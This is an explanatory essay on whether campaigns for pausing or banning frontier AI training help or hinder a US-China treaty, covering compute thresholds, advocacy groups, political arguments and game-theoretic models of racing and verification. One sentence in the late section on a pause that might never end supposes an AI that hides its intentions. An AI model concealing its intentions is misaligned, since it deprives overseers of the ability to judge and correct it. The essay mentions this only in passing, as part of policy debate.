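# Does Advocating Strict Limits on Frontier AI Help or Hinder an International Agreement?

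## What has been proposed and who has to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training their successors. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, employees and heads of the leading AI companies have called on governments or developers to stop, slow or ban that work. They usually propose doing so through an international agreement that includes the United States and China. People who would welcome such an agreement disagree about whether these calls help. Some expect public pressure to get governments to consider a subject they would otherwise ignore. Others fear that strict demands make the idea of an agreement look extreme, or make it sound like agreeing to fall behind a rival.

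### What there is to limit

A frontier model begins as a network of many billions of numbers, called parameters, with random values. During training, computers have the network predict what comes next in text, code and images, then adjust the parameters to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The developer then trains the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, a stage called post-training, before customers use it. Running the finished model is called inference, and most proposals to limit AI would not restrict it.

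Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers had trained about 30 such models by 2025, according to an estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence. The institute, known as MIRI, is a Californian research group that wants a ban. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres and running for weeks or months.

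Training can be limited because it depends on hardware that can be monitored. A data centre that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide, and its chips come through a narrow supply chain. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, an article by PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt, lists the chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan alone manufactures the most advanced chips. The article also describes the American company Nvidia as the only designer of these chips, but Google designs its own, so MIRI's statement that Nvidia designs most AI chips is safer. A government or a treaty body could therefore set a compute threshold, a limit on training measured in FLOP, and enforce it by monitoring the hardware.

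Limits on computing power become less effective over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers reach the same capability with less. In its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) expects that someone could eventually train a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, so it would also consider limits on publishing new training methods and on improving chips. In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly suggests that control over supercomputers might gain a few decades, after which a government would have to restrict ordinary computers or give up.

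### The demands

A limit on AI can be unilateral, meaning one country or company adopts it whatever its rivals do, or conditional, meaning it binds a party only if named rivals accept it too. Much of the disagreement over the proposals below is about whether they were meant to be unilateral or conditional.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to training more capable models, usually while existing models stay in use. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI development continued. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium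 if the laboratories did not act quickly. This wording made the request conditional on the key actors' participation, but the letter addressed companies, named no country and did not explain how a Chinese laboratory would come to take part.

When a group of people who feared AI debated pauses later in 2023, Alexander reports, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version. Most participants thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump when it ended.

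PauseAI wants to pause the training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build it safely and under democratic control. The pause would have no end date, and would be permanent if nobody ever learned to control such systems. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and new releases. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt, and PauseAI's *FAQ* says almost all existing AI would remain legal.

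Those numbers are out of date. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so a pause at that threshold today would forbid companies to train models of a size they already sell. In a later version, PauseAI (2025) replaced the mention of GPT-4 in its opening demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. The request includes no prohibitions, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee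 Open Letter* (2026) that the signatories wanted to prepare a mechanism and had not called for a change of speed now. He thought this allowed people to sign even if they were unsure whether it was time to slow down. The statement strongly favors mutual action, since the signatories wrote that competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei then asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he still rejects a pause.

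A prohibition is a ban on a class of AI that lasts until stated conditions hold, or for good. This class is usually superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities across nearly all tasks. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. The organisers did not object to AI in general, and their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, praised AI tools as a way to help people flourish.

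The statement doesn't specify which countries would be bound, what threshold would apply or who would enforce it, so it calls neither for one country to act alone nor for a ban that depends on others joining. Nobody has yet built what it would ban, so a working prohibition has to apply to an earlier stage of AI development, perhaps much earlier than many signatories had in mind. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

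The remaining kind of demand concerns data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill of 25 March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a House version on 24 June. The Senate bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the gains, and prevented new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Existing centres could keep running, and companies could keep training AI models on the chips already in them.

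This halt is a unilateral limit, because it would bind American builders whatever China or any other country did. The bill would also give foreign governments a reason to follow, by banning exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws.

### Together or alone

Opponents often answer calls for a pause as if the speaker wanted America to stop by itself. Alexander mocked this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps refuting a unilateral one. He concludes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he quotes supporters as evidence. PauseAI's members write that they are "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China must sign too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, writes that he wants enough major powers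 to say they are willing to halt that no country loses by agreeing. David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then everyone else.

In October 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre publicised a call by more than 60 civil society organisations and experts for a global moratorium on frontier AI. Members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, joined the call (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). In November, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to demand a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. One of them, a former software engineer, explained to Agence France-Presse that if only Anthropic slows, OpenAI takes the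 lead, and if only the United States slows, China does (published in Greek by Enikos as *Stop The AI Race*).

PauseAI's texts vary in how far they support one country pausing alone. Its 2024 proposal opens by saying that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", starting with the United States or even California. The next paragraph concedes that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long unless others pause too. PauseAI's article on feasibility goes further, arguing that a ban in the United States alone could halt cutting-edge development because China is far enough behind to join a treaty later. By contrast, PauseAI's *Theory of Change* starts from the premise that no single country will pause, and its *Mitigating pause failures* warns that a national pause could leave an uncooperative actor to build the first human-level AI. These positions are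 consistent if the national pause is a short first step towards a treaty, which is probably what the group means. Still, opponents who say PauseAI has called for countries to act alone can quote the opening of the 2024 proposal.

Alexander describes a "surgical" unilateral pause, in which the leading developers stop just before their models become dangerous and only for as long as their lead lasts. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. A single company could do this without anyone's consent, but it would have to know how close its models were to becoming dangerous and how large its lead was.

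The word "conditional" has a second meaning in this debate. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which states would pause once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. The pause would depend on the level of danger rather than on what rivals do.

### From demand to treaty

Before a demand can become a treaty, it has to get onto a government's agenda, which means that officials with authority spend time on it and raise it with their counterparts abroad. PauseAI hopes to achieve this through summits of national leaders. Negotiators then have to agree on a text. They must settle which training to limit, at what threshold and for how long, as well as verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying. Signing the treaty ends the negotiation but usually does not yet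 bind the state.

To ratify a treaty, the United States needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. An American president can avoid the Senate vote by concluding an executive agreement instead, but that is a weaker commitment at home. A treaty can remain signed but unratified for decades. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. After ratification, each government has to comply indefinitely by passing domestic rules, admitting whatever inspections it has accepted, and holding its companies and its own agencies to the limit.

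Advocates differ on who should go first. PauseAI proposes a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations, although its strategy page allows for a small group of countries to start and others to follow. MIRI would begin with the United States and China. On its suggested path, the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking chips at home. They then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate verifiable limits and test the verification together only after these steps, and other countries join later. If MIRI is right about the order, the first successes of a campaign for a ban would be measures such as chip tracking and notification, which don't themselves limit AI development.

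### Whose agreement counts

The United States and China need to agree first because, according to MIRI, they lead the world in AI capabilities by a substantial margin. A limit that left out either one would leave a leading developer free to continue. The United States is home to Nvidia and most of the leading companies, so it can restrain much of the field by domestic law and slow others by refusing to export chips. But Alexander expects China's own chips to eventually become good enough that export controls no longer slow the country, at which point only China's consent or some form of coercion would hold a limit in place.

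Other countries have less to give up but can still contribute. The Netherlands can control what ASML sells. TSMC makes the most advanced chips in Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, so a treaty open only to member states would leave it out. Governments of large markets can also set rules that affect companies beyond their borders. In El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections*, Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, argues that European and Californian rules already force companies to adapt their models worldwide. That reasoning works for safety tests on products, but less well for a limit on training, because a company can train its models somewhere else.

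David Gould, a volunteer with PauseAI Australia, says Australia could press both the United States and China, because it has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with Beijing. He first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 per cent, and now puts it higher but well below 50. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Such a group can build institutions that the United States and China could use later, but it cannot commit either country to a limit.

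### Three questions

Advocacy could affect whether states negotiate, what they agree to and whether they comply, and each effect needs different evidence. Evidence about whether states negotiate includes meetings, official agendas and leaders who feel free, or feel forced, to raise the subject. The effect on what they agree to would show in the text, including how strict the threshold is, whether there is a real limit or just a hotline, and whether promises are verified. The effect on compliance would show in ratification votes, funding for inspectors and how politically damaging it would be to quit. These effects could differ, since a campaign might lead governments to negotiate but also narrow what they can accept. No treaty limiting frontier training is in force, so evidence on compliance has to come from other technologies.

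## Arguments that advocacy helps or hinders an agreement

Nobody can observe what would have happened over the past few years without the campaigners, so arguments about what they achieve are mostly predictions about how politicians, voters and rival governments react when someone demands a halt.

### Attention and voters

PauseAI and MIRI both reason that loud calls for a pause should make talks more likely, even if the callers have no finished draft. Officials are short of time and deal with what people press on them, and no government negotiates a treaty that nobody has raised. Campaigners add that "pause AI" is about as much policy as fits in a slogan, whereas a demand to regulate AI well takes a paragraph to explain and companies can decide for themselves what it means.

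In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, accepts that a pause is getting attention but doubts that the attention will lead to anything. He wrote the essay shortly after Senator Sanders introduced the data-centre moratorium. He argues that interest in a pause comes from the populist wings of both American parties, from Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right. The two senators' earlier joint causes, such as capping credit-card interest, made little progress. According to Leicht, centrist senators, whose votes a federal bill needs, see joint support from the two as a sign that an idea is unserious.

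*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply by a supporter of a pause, objects that Leicht assumes a fairly stable political climate. It cites research by Blue Rose, a polling firm, which found that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue. A comment under the reply defends campaigners on the grounds that pausing AI is such an obvious idea that an anti-AI movement would probably have taken it up without them. If so, they did little harm by spreading the idea, but they can't claim much credit for it either.

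Campaigners probably helped if officials add limits on frontier AI to an agenda soon after an appeal and cite the appeal, but probably didn't if the subject comes up only after an accident or an alarming new model.

Advocates can get a hearing from politicians more easily than a commitment, because politicians who restrain AI companies make wealthy opponents. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, counts 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States and a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The founder thinks lobbyists do best while policy stays technical and obscure, and lose influence once an issue starts to decide elections. On this argument, politicians who want a limit need voters who will reward them for it, and advocacy can win those voters over.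 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) likewise suggests that broadening its base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), doubts that safety advocates would keep control of a mass movement. Such a movement needs a simple, fixed demand, while the useful policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, for example, would now be defending an unworkable rule. People would also join out of anger about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those causes are easier to rally around than loss of control. He also fears that a visibly organised movement would devalue existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition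 was genuine.

*Contra Leicht* answers that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so people who worry about catastrophe should get involved and steer it. In a comment on the piece, Leicht agrees that the movement is coming but doubts that these people could steer it precisely enough to matter.

Local opposition to data centres in America gives his doubt some support. More than 800 community groups in 49 states oppose data-centre projects, by the founder's count, and they complain about water, electricity bills and noise. Those voters could reward a senator for blocking a data centre without caring whether China signs an agreement. The argument from voters would look much stronger if politicians who gained votes on AI went on to press for talks with Beijing, and weaker if they stopped at planning rules and power prices.

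### Radicals and moderates

A strict demand might also help by making moderate proposals seem more acceptable. A movement's radicals can raise or lower support for its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. If the effect is positive, a senator who would once have opposed mandatory testing might find it mild compared with a ban. Measures such as chip tracking would then be easier to pass, and a treaty could later build on them.

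Leicht objects that the radical flank effect depends on moderates who share the radicals' aim but prefer gentler means, and he finds none in Congress. He reports that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the Sanders bill within hours as "idiocy" and "China First". He expects others to condemn the moratorium too, as doing so is an easy way to show that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology.

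I'd be a strange defeat for the radicals, though, if a senator condemned the pause in order to pass a testing requirement.

That is how moderates are supposed to benefit, and Leicht half concedes the point when he writes that good policy always needs bad ideas nearby to moderate between. Denunciations alone are therefore weak evidence either way. Better evidence is whether the moderates' own bills address catastrophic risk or foreign agreement at all, and whether they gain votes after the strict proposal appears. Leicht's remark that a recent proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin hardly seems to concern the same issues supports his case more than the insults do. He also reads the research on environmental protest as showing that radicals help moderates only when people can tell the two apart, which is harder in AI safety because the groups often share funders.

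People who agree about the danger are split in the same way. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris calls people who seek burdensome restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI, "radicals". He counts himself a moderate because he looks for less burdensome precautions that AI companies might adopt. He argues that working as a moderate helps a person's judgement, because moderates have to persuade company staff who know the subject and will notice a bluff. Radicals address politicians and the public, who mostly won't notice one, so they feel less pressure to get details right and more pressure to sound confident. Shlegeris accepts that working with companies can make moderates too friendly to them, and that his argument doesn't show the moderates' overall strategy is correct.

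Yudkowsky replied in the comments that wanting to seem moderate distorts judgement too. His example was a forecast from around 2021 that put human-level AI near 2050. It sounded sensible to moderates, but he thinks it was plainly wrong at the time. Another commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, pointing out that someone can hold extreme views and still act on them by moderate means.

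For a treaty, Shlegeris's point matters most when negotiators draft the terms. They will need thresholds that fit current training methods, and people in daily contact with engineers are more likely to get these right. But easy precautions at one company do little to persuade China to negotiate. Some people therefore hope that campaigners will create the pressure while specialists write the policy. This works only if the specialists can get a nuanced policy passed when campaigners are demanding a simpler one. If an obsolete threshold stayed in a bill because supporters insisted on it, that would be a sign that the specialists can't do this.

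Moderates also risk having their silence taken for opposition. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried about this in *We're not ready* (2023). He declined to campaign for any particular policy but said he didn't want to be even a small obstacle to "big things happening".

### How plainly to talk about extinction

MIRI wants people who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone to say so, while other advocates would rather start with jobs, deepfakes or bioterrorism. Nate Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (2025), thinks the milder approach backfires because listeners notice when someone is arguing from a secondary worry and stop trusting them. He also argues that a government worried about deepfakes will adopt remedies that don't address superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from one concern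 to the other. He recalls a dinner at which people concerned about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.

Soares offers firmer evidence in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he thinks they approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet endorse it in public. Praise for a book is also much weaker support than a vote for a treaty.

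Defeats are hard to learn from, as Soares's disagreement with a friend over California's SB 1047 shows. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose strong regulation. After the governor vetoed the bill, the friend, who had helped write it, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation because its requirements were so modest. He admits that the evidence didn't favor either explanation.

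*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for the milder approach with the general public. It cites a British trial in which extinction was the least effective of the AI harms tested at making people willing to act. It also contrasts the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is weak, since signing takes less effort than marching. The essay's better example is Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and over what Instagram's algorithm had shown her, led to a law much broader than her case.

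The disagreement is partly about audiences. The same essay credits the three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with using the extinction argument to win public support for AI safety measures from over a hundred British parliamentarians. A treaty needs some officials who understand why training itself has to stop, and enough voters to back them, so speaking plainly about extinction may suit officials, while arguments about nearer harms may suit voters. If legislators who came to the subject through child safety or jobs go on to support limits on frontier training, that would be evidence that the gradual route works, but if they lose interest once chatbots have age checks, that would support Soares's view.

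### Waiting for an accident

Many supporters of a treaty doubt that governments would sign one today, but want it ready for use after a serious accident. They reason that governments in a crisis use plans that already exist, and that a frightening incident could briefly make leaders willing to stop. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue suggests that the United States and China build the means of pausing in advance, and agree on a red line that would activate the pause and "green lines", the safety conditions for winding it down.

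Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), want people to prepare for AI accidents that could serve as warnings, but don't expect such accidents to prompt much action. They argue that an AI that causes a survivable disaster would almost have to be far short of superintelligence, so companies could blame the terrorist who used it and ask for permission to build better defences. They cite COVID as a warning that went unheeded. The pandemic may have begun with a laboratory leak, though researchers still dispute this, yet work that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. Their example of preparation is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, even though that government was largely unrelated to them.

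The Iraq war is an awkward model for advocates preparing for an AI disaster, because it suggests that a prepared group can direct the response to a shock at almost any target. After such a disaster, supporters of a treaty would have to compete with people who want a faster military AI programme. The case for preparing would be stronger if officials then blamed the development of more powerful AI and took up a text that advocates had already circulated, but weaker if they blamed a particular user or country and sped up AI development.

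### What governments hear

Campaigning in one country may also change what another country expects. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that if two countries would each hold back provided the other did, whether they do so can depend on what each expects of the other. A government that assumes its rival will race gives the rival a reason to race, while credible signs that a country is willing to hold back make mutual restraint more likely. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, adds that such signs don't help if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side would race anyway.

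Protesters can't commit their government to restraint, however. Beijing could conclude from American protests that American companies will soon face restrictions at home, and that it only has to wait. If Chinese officials cited American calls for restraint when proposing talks, that would be evidence that the advocacy had helped, whereas Chinese commentary that treated the calls as a chance to catch up would suggest it had backfired.

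Officials in Washington often hear a call to pause AI as a call for the US to pause alone. Soares recounts an exchange in which an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The interviewer hadn't mentioned China, and Vance didn't consider a pause that China joined. If officials usually hear the demand this way, they will reject it before anyone describes a mutual pause.

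Krueger, like other leading advocates, wants a mutual pause. He says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. Alexander complains that the misunderstanding about whether the pause would be mutual crowds out better objections, such as that China might not agree, or might agree and then cheat.

Leicht's other charge is more serious because it doesn't depend on what advocates want. A treaty takes a long time, while Congress could pass a domestic moratorium before an election. He expects politicians to choose the faster option and promise to pursue an international agreement later. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, and he doubts that export controls could prevent this as supply chains shift. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) similarly argues that calling a national pause a "stop-gap" doesn't ensure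 that a global pause will follow.

*Contra Leicht* predicts that the national security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would either veto it or work towards an international one. Leicht replies that this requires security officials to be strong enough to delay a popular measure for months or years, yet unable or unwilling to stop it outright. He also thinks that a movement able to win sixty senators would probably win the president. His critic answers that Leicht's own scenario is just as narrow, since it requires advocates to have enough influence to spoil policy but not enough to shape it. Both have a point, but *Contra Leicht* also says that some advocates would be happy with the slowdown from a data-centre moratorium even if it lacked other pieces, which makes it harder to dismiss Leicht's worry on the grounds that almost nobody wants a unilateral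 pause.

Leicht would be right about the coalition if legislators dropped the export ban from the Sanders bill to win votes but kept the moratorium, and wrong if they made the moratorium conditional on rivals joining. One test of the simpler misunderstanding is whether officials who reject a pause change their answer when someone offers them a mutual one.

Warnings about AI may also draw people into the race to build it. A warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners conclude that they should build it first. Early warnings about superintelligence had this effect on some of the people who went on to build AI companies. Even some supporters of a pause fear that politicians, who have far greater resources, will react the same way. In one version of this argument, a half-convinced government is the most dangerous kind, because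 it sees AI as a decisive weapon but doesn't yet fear losing control of it.

The usual reply is that the race has already started, so campaigners have little left to reveal. This is more convincing now than in 2023, though governments could still do much more to speed AI up. If the founders of a state AI programme cited the warnings as a reason for starting it, that would be evidence that the warnings did harm. If they cited a rival's models or chips instead, the warnings probably made little difference.

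### The cost of failing

Leicht expects a failed campaign for a pause to make AI politics worse, with the pause becoming the standard example of a bad idea. A pause that governments adopted too early could do similar damage, because people might call it pointless and refuse the next one if they saw no results. Karnofsky thought, with low confidence, that a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, was enforced unevenly, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms.

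Campaigners answer that a pause becomes more acceptable as people get used to the idea, and that they had little political support to lose. Negotiations can also restart after they stall, as nuclear arms talks did. If failure discredits a proposal, the next one should attract fewer sponsors, even for milder measures, whereas if campaigners are right that familiarity helps, it should attract at least as many.

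Campaigners and officials have limited time, so working on a treaty that may never come might also displace work on domestic rules. Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, both at home and abroad. He would then build a market for independent audits and choose narrow interventions for the problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht* asks what he would do if the auditors found that only a global pause would be enough.

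Carlsmith is also more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, because national governments already have the means to enforce rules on companies. But he notes that domestic restraint has limited effect if another country continues development, and that foreign competition complicates the case for it. Progress on a treaty could therefore help domestic law by weakening the objection that China will get ahead. If work on a treaty does compete with work on domestic law, we should expect legislators who take up a treaty to sponsor fewer domestic bills afterwards.

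### Too early, or for ever

A successful campaign could also go wrong if it brings a pause too early. A country or company can use its lead only once, and an early pause may use it up when the extra time is least valuable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models when to pause. He assumes that safety work advances fastest just after developers become able to build artificial general intelligence, and later becomes very slow. This is plausible, since researchers could study the actual system once it can be built. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

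In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. Developers test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, then use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. Under the best policy, they usually launch within a year or two if the initial risk was low, and wait longer if it was higher. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. In the model, he considers only the interests of people alive today, which favours shorter delays because some of them will die while waiting for the benefits of AI.

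Supporters of an early pause reply that nobody knows where the last safe point to stop is, and that stopping just short of it would be reckless because any breach of the agreement could then be disastrous. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, so a campaign that waited for the ideal moment would start too late. This is a strong reason to start talks early, but a weaker reason to stop development early, since governments could agree now on a pause that starts later, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. An early pause would look like a mistake if the leader learned little about safety while a rival caught up, but a good decision if the rival slowed down too.

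Other critics fear that a pause lasting until someone proves advanced AI safe might never end. Nobody can currently prove this, especially for an AI that might hide its intentions. People who dislike AI for other reasons would also want to extend the pause, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. As training became cheaper, enforcement would need increasing surveillance, perhaps under something close to a world government. Carlsmith supports having the option to stop, but he too worries that international restraint would concentrate power over AI. Governments that expect such an outcome have a reason not to sign.

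States can amend treaties or withdraw from them, however, and any state that came to see advanced AI as safe and profitable would have a strong motive to do either. Negotiators could also include an expiry date, regular reviews and agreed conditions for restarting development. If governments still refused a treaty with those provisions, fear of a permanent ban would probably not be their main objection.

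## Models of when states gain from a mutual limit

A government might also refuse a treaty because it expects to do better by racing. Game theorists can work out when that expectation is right. They write down what each country gets from every combination of choices, then look for equilibria, which are combinations where neither country would gain by changing only its own choice.

### A two-country game

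In this illustrative game with arbitrary payoffs, two equally capable countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 100. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100, whether or not it was racing. The chance of catastrophe is q if one country races and p if both do.

- A lone racer gets 100(1 − q) − 100q.
- A lone pauser gets −100q, because it wins nothing and still suffers any catastrophe.
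- Each of two racers gets 50(1 − p) − 100p, because each has an even chance of winning.
- Each of two pausers gets 40, the value of carrying on with existing AI.

Suppose both governments put q at 0.05 and p at 0.10. If its rival pauses, a country gets 90 by racing and 40 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 35 by racing and −5 by pausing. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 35, when they could have had 40 each by both pausing. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, and many people who call a pause impossible have it in mind.

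Now suppose both governments are much more worried, and put q at 0.5 and p at 0.6. If both pause, each still gets 40, and if both race, each gets −40. If only one races, it gets 0 and the other gets −50. Each country does best to pause if its rival pauses, but if the rival races, racing is still slightly better than pausing alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Both pausing and both racing are equilibria.

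In a stag hunt, a mutual pause needs no threat of punishment, but each country still has to believe that the other will pause. A country should pause if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival will when q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, or at least about a 53 per cent chance when q = 0.4 and p = 0.45.

The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt at q = 0.30, where a lone racer gets exactly 40. If p is below about 0.07, two racers each get more than 40, so neither country would gain from a mutual limit.

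Verification can make a pause stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries agree to pause, one cheats, and the other finds out in time with probability d, after which both race. The cheat's expected payoff is dT + (1 − d)L, where T is the payoff when both race and L is the payoff from racing alone. A mutual pause is worth 40, so a country gains nothing by cheating if d ≥ (L − 40)/(L − T). At q = 0.05 and p = 0.10, that threshold is 50/55, or about 0.91.

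| q | p | Cheating undetected | Both race | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 90 | 35 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 80 | 27.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 60 | 12.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 40 | −2.5 | none |

Greater fear of the risk can therefore partly make up for weaker verification. If advocates persuaded both governments that q was 0.20 rather than 0.05, a treaty could work even if inspectors caught fewer than half as many cheats. Likewise, better inspection would allow an agreement between governments that are less afraid.

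Both governments must be persuaded, though. If one still thinks q is 0.05, it will be tempted to cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 0.91, however worried the other is. Alarm on one side could even make a treaty harder to keep. Suppose country A puts q at 0.3 and p at 0.6, while country B puts q at 0.05 and p at 0.10. If A catches B cheating, A expects −40 from racing and −30 from staying paused, so it stays paused. If B knows this, it can cheat without fear of a response.

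### What the published models add

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a very similar game but values a mutual pause at zero. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that winning could be worth a great deal to an individual leader, who might expect superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. The philosophy teacher replied that government decision-makers mostly don't take life extension into account. This is probably true for now, but arguably many governments mostly don't take extinction into account either.

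*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a country that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. A country that pauses can still win later, so the moratorium only delays the contest.

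They measure the harm from losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win. If the countries are equal, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, their formulas imply that a country would join a mutual pause once this harm reaches about 1.6. At about 8.9, it would pause even if its rival raced. Below the lower threshold, both countries race ("Preemption"). Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt ("Trust"). Above the higher one, both pause without needing any assurance ("Safe Harmony"). If one country is far enough ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races to overtake it ("Subversion").

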